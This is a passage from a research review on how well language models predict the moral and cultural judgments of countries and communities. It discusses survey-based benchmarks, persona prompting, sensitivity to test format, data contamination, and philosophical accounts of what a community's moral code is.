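|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People agreed with one another least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. The researchers connect this with older findings in psychology that people see more variety in their own group than in others. Someone from Leeds knows many British people who ignore British etiquette, but may know nothing about Finnish saunas except the rule printed in the scenario, and so judges by that rule. If this explanation is right, outsiders are risky judges for a test of cultural knowledge, because they will agree with one another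 more than local people do, which will make their answers look more reliable.

The result should be read with some caution because the groups of participants were small. If four people answer a question on which opinion is evenly divided between two options, the more common answer gets 69% of the responses on average. The comparison between home and foreign scenarios is therefore fair only if the groups for each were about the same size. Also, one of the paper's examples of people disagreeing about their own country is a greeting in Zimbabwe, but none of the participants came from Zimbabwe.

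People's answers about what they would do often differed from their answers about what most people would find appropriate. In Brazil, 42.1% of choices favoured the personal preference on the first question and 30.0% on the second. In South Africa, the figures were 33.9% and 41.1%. Perfect predictions of South Africans' own choices would therefore be inaccurate as predictions of what they think most people would find appropriate.

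### Matching the majority

The same study tested GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models with four to eight billion parameters each. The models often picked the option that most people had picked, which is fairly easy because most people follow the custom in most scenarios. Without a persona, Qwen said that following the custom was appropriate 96.6% of the time, while people said so roughly three quarters of the time. Qwen matched the majority well but had the largest error of the six models on the share of people who considered the custom appropriate.

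The researchers tested whether the models could tell contested scenarios from settled ones. They gave each model personas with different countries, ages and sexes, then checked whether its answers varied more between personas on the scenarios that people disagreed about. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini.

This is a poor result, but the test was hard. The personas hardly changed the models' answers. On the question of what is appropriate, 96.4% of a model's answers to a typical scenario were the same, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The human figures are also imprecise, because only two or three dozen people judged each scenario. A model might also be able to predict that people disagree about a custom and still give the most likely answer for every persona. Asking it what percentage of people would follow the custom would be a more direct test.

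Personas also didn't reliably bring the models closer to people in other respects. When the prompt included the participant's country, age and sex, the average error in the share following the custom fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen. The error rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek and rose slightly for Llama and Mistral.

In a much larger set of scenarios without human answers, the models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. This may be because the models treat people in some countries as individuals and people in others as followers of a rule, or because the customs themselves differ by country. Some customs, such as religious dress, may really be harder to set aside.

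### How models flatten groups

The best-known evidence that models portray members of a group as too alike comes from the United States. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on race, sex, age and disability. The questions included what life is like for a member of the group and what the person thinks about political topics such as immigration.

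The researchers collected 100 answers per identity from each source. All four models gave less varied answers than people did, by nearly every measure. When they sorted the answers into five categories, the 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

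Wang and colleagues also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. For the question about daily life, they compared four models on six measures, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

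They suggest this happens because writers seldom state their own identity. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often written by someone who isn't blind, so a model prompted with those words draws on what others have written. In support of this, prompts with a name typical of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, usually produced answers closer to those of Black men than the label "Black man" did. The same could happen with moral views, since much of the English text that mentions Moroccans, for example, is presumably written by people who aren't Moroccan.

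The researchers ran these models in the summer of 2023, so they are old, and few of the questions are about morality. But later models' answers also lack variety. Zhang and colleagues counted how many different options appeared among the answers to World Values Survey questions. People used an average of 3.61 options per question, while the six small models used just over two before survey training, which narrowed their answers further.

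Some of this lack of variation comes from how the model is prompted. A hundred women differ in age, politics and temperament, but a model told a hundred times to answer as a woman gets the same information each time.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) try to add the missing variety by describing people in the prompts by their values instead of their country or demographic group. They draw these profiles from a population's survey answers and then combine the model's replies. The replies still vary too little, so the method also widens their spread without changing the average. This can match the amount of disagreement in a country, but it doesn't ensure that the model assigns each view to the right people.

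Most published scores can't show whether a model captures disagreement within a country. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a model can match a group's average by giving every member the same typical values. Predicting individuals' answers is much harder. In *SocioBench* (2025), which uses records of more than 480,000 respondents in over 30 countries, models did this correctly only 30% to 40% of the time.

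### Do models agree more than people on moral questions?

Moral questions may be an exception to the general pattern. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used a method from anthropology that treats a group's answers as if they came from a shared but unknown answer key. The method estimates the key from the correlations between respondents and measures how much of their agreement a single key can explain. Pothugunta and Lalor applied it to WVS respondents in ten countries, and separately to the answers of ten models, each given six prompts naming the country.

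On religious values, the models' consensus answers matched people's on every question in the five more ethnically mixed countries and on 80% of questions in the other five. The models also agreed with one another more than people did. On ethical values, the consensus answers matched on only 34% of questions in the more mixed countries and 50% in the others, and the models agreed with one another less than people did. Exact matches are harder on the ethical questions because most of them have ten options.

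The variety came from combining ten models, from small versions of Qwen to GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that any of them captured people's moral disagreements. Each model could have given one rigid set of answers.

### Religious and ethnic communities

Hardly anyone has tested whether language models can predict the moral judgments of a particular religious or indigenous community, partly because there is little data. A national survey of 1,200 people includes about 24 members of a community that makes up 2% of the population, and a percentage based on 24 people is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Researchers who want to study such a community usually have to survey its members themselves.

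In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against Pew surveys about religion from 12 Asian countries and territories. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it. The models matched public opinion fairly well on broad social issues but poorly on religious ones, especially for minorities. Adding demographic details or using a local language reduced the errors but did not remove them. In separate tests for bias, the models rated negative statements about Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones.

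Related studies measure how often religion and minorities appear in models' text. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that 27 models answering everyday ethical questions brought up religion less often than people expected. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) finds that generated stories about rituals in four Indian states overrepresented Hindus relative to their share of the population. In three of the states, this persisted when the prompt asked for diversity. A model may still be able to predict what Muslims in Rajasthan think about marriage, but users won't learn those views from stories that rarely include Muslims.

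*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) reports that training models on subgroups improved average performance but often widened the gaps between subgroups.

The closest thing to a test on small ethnic communities is *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), which covers stories rather than moral judgments. Members of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture, and five models rated the same stories. The models' ratings correlated with Luo raters' at 0.82 to 0.89, but with AmaXhosa raters' at only 0.26 to 0.40. For stories about the Xichangana community, the models' scores were in the 60s, while members' scores averaged 24.5.

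The Xichangana raters also agreed poorly with one another, which makes their ratings hard for any model to predict. Poor agreement can't fully explain why the models failed to predict the AmaXhosa ratings, because AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as Luo raters did.

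## How far the results depend on the design of the test

A poor match between a model and a community can come from the test as well as the model. Raters may disagree, as the Xichangana raters did, and a model may answer differently when the options appear in another order. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) measured how much details like option order matter in studies of cultural alignment.

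Researchers tested whether a model's alignment with a culture is stable when only the format of a question changes, whether alignment on a few issues extends to others, and whether a prompt can steer a model to represent a chosen culture. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large each question three times and averaged the answers.

### Reversing the answer options

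The stability test used 180 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and Pew, with data from 15 countries, including Brazil, Jordan, Nigeria and Japan. Each question had four options. In one version of "How important is religion in your life?", option 1 was "Very important" and option 4 was "Not at all important". Another version reversed the order. The researchers also had the models reply with either the option's number or its full text.

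The standard deviation between countries in the survey was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five models' answers changed significantly with the format, often by more than 0.114. Reversing a list could therefore move a model's answers farther than a country typically is from the international average.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. On a four-point scale, 0.114 is about a third of one step. A country's average can move that far when some of its people change their answers, but the answer of a model that picks one option can only move in whole steps. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much people's own answers would change if an interviewer reversed the list, though *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes order effects in human surveys as generally modest.

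*Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and found that their answers depended largely on the order and labels of the options, with a preference for whichever option was labelled "A". Persona prompts don't prevent this. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, a small model prompted to answer as a liberal gave an average answer of 0.48, which fell to 0.26 when the scale was reversed.

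Changing the prompt often changes a model's answers only slightly. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested a model on 249 World Values Survey questions with eight different prompts. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers were the same option or one next to it.

Researchers can cancel a model's bias toward options in certain positions by shuffling the options and averaging the results, and *QSTN* (2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. But if a model always picks the first option, the averaged results will make it appear to hold a moderate view on everything, even though the model was responding only to the order of the options.

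### The cover letters

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a simulated hiring decision. They took 100 cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions and had GPT-4o write two contrasting versions of each letter, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The five models then rated the letters.

Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects, at most 0.088. Asking for reasons had an effect as large as 0.770 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance (the acceptance of unequal power). The models' preferences also depended on whether the prompt described them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

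Some of these changes were less trivial than the paper suggests. Only the hiring manager's organisation was described as "focused on improvement and progress", which may have contributed to the largest effect of role, on long-term orientation. In the prompt that required reasons, the instructions put them before the rating, but the response template put the rating first. In any case, preferences about cover letters are quite different from moral judgments.

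### From one issue to another

To test the second assumption, the researchers divided 65 countries among the five models, which answered Hofstede's questionnaire as a typical person from each country. They clustered the countries on all six dimensions, then on every smaller set of dimensions, and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely each smaller set reproduced the original clusters. The index was close to chance level with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of the six.

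The clusters based on human data behaved in much the same way, so the finding is mainly about cultures. A country's individualism score is a poor predictor of its other scores in both human and model data. The finding is still a good reason not to call a model "aligned with Japan" based on a few questions. EvalMORAAL supports the same caution for moral questions, since a model's rank on the WVS acts was a poor guide to its rank on the Pew acts.

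Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, examined how answers to different questions correlate. People's views on religion, for example, tend to go with their views on whether mothers should stay at home. He calculated the correlations between all pairs of 143 WVS questions, once over respondents and once over repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. Distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral 7B, in the setup that came closest to Americans' average answers, was 1.62 away from the American pattern. But the runs all used the same model and prompt, so there is no strong reason to expect them to differ as people with different lives do.

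### Steering, and an improbable number

Khan and colleagues then asked the models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. With a prompt tuned by MIPROv2, the optimiser that Eren and colleagues later used, the ratio was 1.94.

The figure of 6.14 is hard to believe. If country averages on a question have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries typically differ by 0.114 × √2, or 0.16, and

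6.14 × 0.16 = 0.98

which is almost the full length of the scale. If 0.114 already describes the difference between two countries, the result is 0.70. A model that answered at random would be only about 0.4 away from a typical country. Models that had never heard of Nigeria should have done better than this, so there may be an error in the coding of the answers or in the calculation.

The ratio of 1.94 is more plausible because it implies a distance of 0.2 to 0.3. It means that even with a tuned prompt, another country's survey results were closer to Nigerian opinion than the answers of a model answering as a Nigerian.

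### A missing "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives. Their prompts made the model choose between saving some number of people in one country and saving some number of people in another.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it preferred to save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some nationalities over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

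This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a deep preference for Pakistani lives, but doesn't quite refute it. A person with a slight bias would also choose "No preference" if offered it, because it is the respectable answer. The new test also compared only one life with one life, whereas the original varied the numbers. If GPT-4o chose to save nine Pakistanis over ten Americans, that would be evidence that it values their lives unequally, however it answered when the numbers were equal. Repeating the unequal choices with a neutral option would be a stronger test.

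### What holds up in default answers

In Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, the cultural map used by Tao and colleagues gets a similar check. The researchers asked 12 models the same ten questions with 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompts) / spread between models

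The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations, or 42%. The question about abortion had the highest typical ratio. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved one of the small Qwen models by only 0.11.

A high ratio means that the test can't reliably distinguish the models from one another, though it may still place them correctly relative to countries. If all 12 models had nearly identical values, the spread between them would be close to zero, and even a little noise would exceed it.

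Ten of the models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and under neutral prompts all ten fell in its self-expression half, where most Western countries are. So the general Western lean of default answers holds, at least with English prompts. But the models' positions varied a lot. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer, were about three units apart, so claims about which country a model most resembles are much less secure.

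Generation settings can make these claims even less reliable. Libovický measured the squared difference between models' answers and Americans', averaged over the questions. When Mistral 7B reasoned first and sampled its words partly at random, the difference was 0.022, similar to that between two Western countries. When it always used the most probable word, the difference was 0.188, far above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Many papers don't report this setting fully. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined a well-known simulation of survey respondents and found that its correlation with human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on choices like these.

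### Are forecasts steadier?

Most of these tests asked models for their own preferences or had them play a person. Forecasts of a community's judgments could well be steadier, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Many forecasts are also given as a number, so there is no list of options to reverse.

The best evidence that the results hold when the test's design changes comes from the 90-society study, where the models remained weak across countries after the question was reworded or the scale changed. Eriksson and colleagues also checked the effect of a typo in their main prompt, where a missing space produced "the appropriateness ofargue at a party". When they corrected it for 26 societies, the across-country correlations changed by no more than 0.02, about as much as between identical runs.

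Moral verdicts seem much less steady. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge personal conflicts from Reddit. Changes such as where the instructions appeared affected the verdicts more than anything else the researchers varied. Verdicts matched 67.6% of the time between the structured formats and 35.7% across all three formats.

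But a model's forecasts can vary from run to run even when their average is steady. In the 90-society study, GPT-5.4's estimates of how societies differ had a reliability of only 0.59, meaning that a second set of five replies would correlate with the first at about that level. Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.94 but the lowest correlation with the survey, because it gave much the same wrong ranking of countries each time.

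Forecasts also appear to depend on format. When Cao and colleagues trained models to predict how a country's answers are distributed, shuffling the options hurt accuracy at least as much as naming the wrong country. Forecasts made by choosing from a list may therefore be as sensitive to format as the opinions a model states. Strimling and colleagues found that even when Claude Sonnet 4 gave its forecasts as free numbers, they clustered at values such as 3.25, 4.25 and 6.75.

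A direct test would ask the same model for its own view and for Egyptian opinion, and reverse the options for each question. None of these studies did that. Until one does, small differences between models' scores don't look reliable. The finding that models rank acts well within a country but rank countries poorly on a given act looks fairly reliable, because it appears under several prompts and in several models.

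### Trouble on the human side

The results of comparing models with surveys also depend on the test's design. Many of the survey figures are years old, and Khan and colleagues' country prompt didn't specify a year. Adding one would help only if models could track changes in opinion. Most models in the 90-society study couldn't, and *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a comparison of 15 models with seven social surveys that found the same weakness.

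Newer data will come from the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, which began interviewing in its first country in December 2025 and in others during 2026. Britain's next World Values Survey round, planned for 2026, will use random sampling, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's College London.

The ratings of everyday norms date from 2023 and 2024, so the age of the data can't explain the weak results on those norms. The ratings' weakness is the sample, which researchers at 125 sites recruited through email, social media and survey companies. Some scenarios had very few ratings in a given society. Leaving out averages based on fewer than 20 people changed the across-country correlations by no more than 0.02. This check addresses small samples, but not a bias that all the samples share, such as having too few older people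 without a university education.

Translation adds differences too, but it can't explain the models' failure with Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which used the same questionnaire. Some researchers also change the questions for the models. Libovický replaced "your life" with "human life" to reduce refusals, so the models answered a slightly different question from the one people answered. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question's typical noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

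### Answers given to please

Respondents sometimes say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. One form of this is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in human surveys. If a tenth of respondents answer 4 on a five-point scale when they think 2, the average rises by 0.2. Acquiescence is one of the answering habits that may have affected the moral stereotyping study.

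Acquiescence is less of a risk for the WVS acts, since people rate how justifiable each one is. The greater risk is that they give answers that make them look respectable. As Libovický notes, WVS respondents give their answers to an interviewer, and a man who thinks wife-beating is sometimes justified may prefer not to tell a stranger. In a country that punishes homosexuality, someone who sees nothing wrong with it has good reason not to say so.

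Because the survey answers include these evasions, a model that correctly predicted private opinion would score worse than one that predicted what people tell interviewers. If the pressure to evade differs between countries, it also distorts the correlation across countries. The 90-society survey has less of this problem because people filled it in online everywhere except Benin and Mauritius. The models also predicted differences between countries poorly on that survey, so the presence of interviewers can't fully explain why they do.

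### Survey results in the training data

The World Values Survey offers its data for free and counts more than 4,000 publications that use them. Models have almost certainly been trained on some of the results, as GPT-3 evidently was on Pew's web page.

There is good evidence that models remember questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. It is harder to check whether models also remember survey results, such as Egypt's average on a World Values Survey item.

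*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tried to detect memorised population statistics by measuring how predictable each question's text was to a model. A model that had memorised the questions should find them predictable and score well on them. The paper reports no positive correlation between unpredictability and score in two models and presents this as reassuring. But by the same reasoning, memorisation would produce a negative correlation. A model could also have learned a statistic from a news article without seeing the question.

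Rewording the questions has the same limitation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of a general-knowledge test, concludes that paraphrasing deals with word-for-word recall, but only new material can detect knowledge picked up from many scattered sources.

Contamination casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. It could explain part of Claude 3 Opus's correlation of 0.90 on the WVS. Strimling and colleagues don't report checking for it in their American study either, although the ratings were more than two years old when they tested the models. In the 90-society study, contamination would make GPT-5.4's result look worse, because the model could barely predict which societies were stricter. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* had published the human findings in 2025, before GPT-5.4 was released.

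The eighth wave of the World Values Survey could be used to rule out contamination. The researchers who run the survey in each country get early access to the new data from around the world and may publish findings before the public release. One of them could record a model's forecasts, with web search switched off, and compare them with results that are not in any model's training data.

The forecasts would also need to beat a simple baseline that repeats each country's answers from the seventh wave. National opinion usually changes slowly, so a model that had memorised the old tables would do well on the new ones. Completely new questions would be a better test, and each country's team can add as many as 40 of its own.

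### How old are the tested models?

Much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, including the best-known results on moral acts.

| Test | Newest models included |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of the 19 WVS acts (EvalMORAAL) | GPT-4o, o1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Reversed options and cover letters (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Tone and wording on the cultural map (Nguyen and Ahmad) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
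| Country prompts on 101 WVS questions (Wedgwood and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Everyday norms in 90 societies (Eriksson and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Default answers compared with Europeans' (Wightman and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 |

Results so far don't show steady progress from one model to the next, though newer models may well do better. On American norms, GPT-5 accounted for slightly more of the variation between scenarios than GPT-4.5 (91% against 89%), but its average error was larger (0.81 points against 0.68). On the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was a little worse than GPT-5 at ranking countries. Nobody can now rerun the test on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew in the summer of 2025.

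None of these studies tested GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 only to review drafts of their paper.

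## Whether matching average answers amounts to applying a community's code

Suppose researchers solved all the problems with the tests, and a future model predicted every country average in the next wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) to the first decimal place before the results were published. The model would have predicted how Kenyans and Poles answer questions about divorce. We still could not conclude from its accuracy whether it can apply Kenyan or Polish moral standards, because that depends on what a community's moral code is.

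### The case that prediction is enough

The best argument that accurate prediction is enough to count as applying a community's code comes from moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the relevant kind as the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On this view, "Polygamy is morally wrong" could be true in one society and false in another.

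On the simplest version, an act is wrong in a community if most of its members condemn it. If so, a model that correctly predicts that most Kenyans condemn an act has also correctly identified the act as wrong in Kenya.

This view is attractive because no outsider has to decide what Kenyans ought to think, and every Kenyan's answer counts equally. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected a theory much like this one but still saw merit in its assumption that ordinary people's views help determine a society's morality, according to Guest (2014) in *Objectivity in Law and Morality*. The view also fits how we treat newcomers. If a woman moves to Lagos and learns to predict what will shock her neighbours, most of us would say she has learned the local morality, without asking for her theory of it.

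Even under this relativism, applying a community's code takes more than most published scores measure. A model has to tell which acts the community condemns, and a correlation doesn't show whether the model draws that line in the right place. The best models in EvalMORAAL were off by about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. An error of that size can reverse the verdict on an act that a country rates near the middle. The relativist also needs to know the share of people who condemn the act, which an average doesn't give.

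Relativists must also say which group counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose religion and nation have opposite values on abortion, and points out that there is no objective way to divide the world into the right groups. They also have to decide whose standards apply. Suppose a Dane asks a chatbot about a polygamous marriage in Senegal. Agent relativists apply the standards of the people being judged, so Senegalese opinion matters. Appraiser relativists, who are more common, apply the standards of whoever is judging, so the Dane couldn't learn whether the marriage is wrong from even a perfect forecast of Senegalese opinion.

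Better surveys and clearer prompts could deal with much of this. The objection that survey answers are the wrong thing to predict is harder to answer.

### What people think and what they think others expect

The WVS asks respondents for their own opinions. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes such personal beliefs from social norms. On her account, people follow a social norm because they believe that most others follow it and that most others think they should follow it too. A norm can therefore survive with almost no private support, as long as people believe that others support it.

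Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found something close to this in Saudi Arabia. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of 30 men from the same area, where the average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters of them guessed too low.

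The researchers told a random half of the men the true number for their session. Each participant then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among the men who hadn't heard the number, 23% chose the app, compared with about 32% of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the participants. About 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% of the informed men and 1% of the others said their wives had interviewed for one. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

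The men might have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers ran a national survey of about 1,500 married men and gave half of them a more private way to answer. These men saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported. Some lists included women working outside the home and some didn't, so the difference between the average counts shows what share of men supported it. The estimate was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. In this survey, 92% of the men underestimated other men's support.

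The researchers also worked with a survey company that was recruiting interviewers. About 300 women could choose between telephoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Telling the women about the 82% figure raised the share choosing the malls from 18% to about 33%.

A model that forecast in 2018 that most young Saudi men accepted women working outside the home would have been right. But only 4% of the men in a national survey that year had a wife who did so. Many things could explain this, but the experiments show that mistaken beliefs about other men's opinions were one cause. A woman would have learned little from the forecast about what her community would hold against her.

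A relativist can reply that if a community's code consists of what people believe others expect, researchers should ask about those beliefs and have models predict the answers instead. PACT, the test of customs against personal preferences, already includes such a question.

This is a good reply, but it oddly implies that Riyadh wives were wrong to take jobs because their husbands were mistaken about one another's views, and that this began to change when a researcher corrected some of the husbands. A rule about hats or handshakes could plausibly work like that, but it is much harder to believe that a woman's freedom to take a job does.

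Answers to a general question can also miss the judgments that matter. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely reproduced the underestimation on the questions taken from Bursztyn and colleagues, but the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how women's work affects the family. People who agree that women should be allowed to work may still disapprove of a mother who takes a night shift while her children are small.

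### Standards people use to criticise one another

People also use a moral code to correct each other and to defend themselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built his account of rules around this. In *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, Dworkin (1972) illustrates Hart's account with a group of churchgoers, who have a rule against hats in church if the men take their hats off, refer to the rule when someone asks why, and criticise anyone who forgets.

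A visiting sociologist who reports that a church has a rule against wearing hats has what Hart calls an external view of the rule. A churchgoer who tells his neighbour to take off his hat has an internal view, because he accepts the rule as a standard for his own conduct and other people's. A model that forecasts survey answers describes a community's judgments from the outside, as the sociologist does.

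Hart's account also gives the relativist a defence, because the sociologist and the churchgoer are talking about the same rule and differ only in their attitude to it. On this view, a model that forecasts accurately would have the content of the code and lack only acceptance of it, which its users may not want it to have.

Dworkin replies that much of morality doesn't work like the rule about hats. The churchgoers think men have to take their hats off partly because that is the practice in their church, which he calls conventional morality. They also agree that lying is wrong, but they would think so even if most people lied. He calls this concurrent morality, because people share the conviction without treating their agreement as a reason for it. If a model's output is that lying is wrong in Ohio because 90% of Ohioans say so, hardly any Ohioan would accept that reason, even though the verdict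 is right.

The simple relativist also has trouble accounting for people who disagree with their community. A vegetarian may say that nobody has the right to kill animals for food, knowing that most people around her accept no such rule. On the simple view, what she says is false until enough people agree with her. Dworkin points out that she is saying the duty already exists and offering it as a reason for society to adopt the rule, so the relativist would misread her by taking her to mean only that there ought to be such a rule.

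An older dispute was about which opinions count as part of a community's morality. The English judge Patrick Devlin argued in *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture from the late 1950s, that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, so it may use the law to preserve that morality. To find out what that morality was, he looked to the ordinary juryman, "the man in the Clapham omnibus", and his feelings of intolerance, indignation and disgust. This method is close to inferring a community's moral code from a survey, with jurors as the sample.

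Dworkin accepted that a community's morality counts but thought Devlin was wrong about what it consists of. As Guest explains, Dworkin thought some opinions don't qualify as moral positions. Someone who hates gay people because they are "sissies" is expressing a prejudice. Someone who says only that an act makes him sick hasn't given a reason, and someone who condemns it because a friend told him to is repeating another person's view. Dworkin also excluded opinions based on factual mistakes, such as the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality was wrong because it caused earthquakes.

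A survey can record opinions held for different reasons as the same number. Suppose 100 people rate an act, and 60 of them choose 1 ("never justifiable") while 40 choose 10. The average is 4.6. Now suppose 30 of the 60 condemn the act only because they mistakenly believe it spreads a disease. If we leave them out, the average of the remaining 70 is 430 / 70, or 6.1. A model that predicts 4.6 has matched the survey average exactly, but Devlin and Dworkin would disagree about whether it has found the community's morality. We would also have to examine the 40 tolerant answers, since some of those people may be repeating what a friend told them.

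It is unclear who should decide which opinions to leave out. Guest admits that people will disagree about what counts as prejudice, and he allows that religious authority might be a special kind of reason. A researcher who removed every answer she considered prejudiced could be left with answers that mostly reflect her own views. A model might well apply the Western standards it tends to express by default. It also seems wrong to ignore people because they can't explain their opinions well, since ordinary people are sometimes surest of the opinions they find hardest to explain.

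In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg expected most readers to conclude that Devlin's conception of popular morality could not be saved. But *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* describes a discussion of Hart's book on the subject in which well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the stronger argument.

Reasons matter even if we keep all 100 people in the sample. The 30 who fear a disease would presumably change their minds if they learned the act was harmless, while someone who condemns it on religious grounds would not. Another community could have the same average of 4.6 even if nobody in it feared the disease. Learning that the act was harmless would then affect the two communities quite differently, and a forecast of their averages wouldn't show why.

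### When majorities contradict themselves

Giving reasons means holding several beliefs that fit together, but a community's majority views can conflict with each other even when every member's own views are consistent. Suppose a man told his brother he would help him move house, then went to a football match instead. His relatives disagree about whether he had promised and about whether breaking a promise is always wrong.

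| Share of relatives | He broke a promise | Breaking promises is always wrong | What he did was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second group thinks that a football match can excuse a broken promise. The third thinks he never made a promise and sees nothing else wrong with what he did. Everyone's views are consistent, but two thirds of people accept each of the statements that together imply he is guilty, and two thirds acquit him.

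A model that predicted these opinions perfectly would output 67%, 67% and 33%. If it then gave the majority answer on each statement, its answers taken together would match the beliefs of none of the relatives. If it gave consistent answers instead, at least one would contradict the majority.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) illustrates the same problem with a government deciding whether it can afford to spend more on health care. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts, where three judges can find, in separate majority votes, that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but that he isn't liable.

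Other ways of counting opinions don't solve the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their 2002 theorem about procedures for combining individuals' judgments. It covers procedures that accept any combination of people whose own judgments are consistent, give everyone equal weight, treat all statements the same way, and decide each statement using only people's judgments of that statement. When the statements are logically connected, as these are, no such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of judgments.

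One way to avoid the contradiction is to give up completeness. If a statement counts as the community's view only when more than two thirds accept it, three connected statements like these can't contradict each other, because at least one person must accept all three. But the relatives would have no shared view on any of the statements under this rule.

The problem shrinks when people mostly agree. If a share a of a community accepts the first premise and a share b accepts the second, then at least a + b − 1 accept both, and therefore the conclusion. When two thirds accept each premise, this guarantees that only one third accept the conclusion, but the guarantee rises to 80% when 90% accept each premise. It falls as premises are added. With five premises, each accepted by 90%, only half the community is guaranteed to accept the conclusion.

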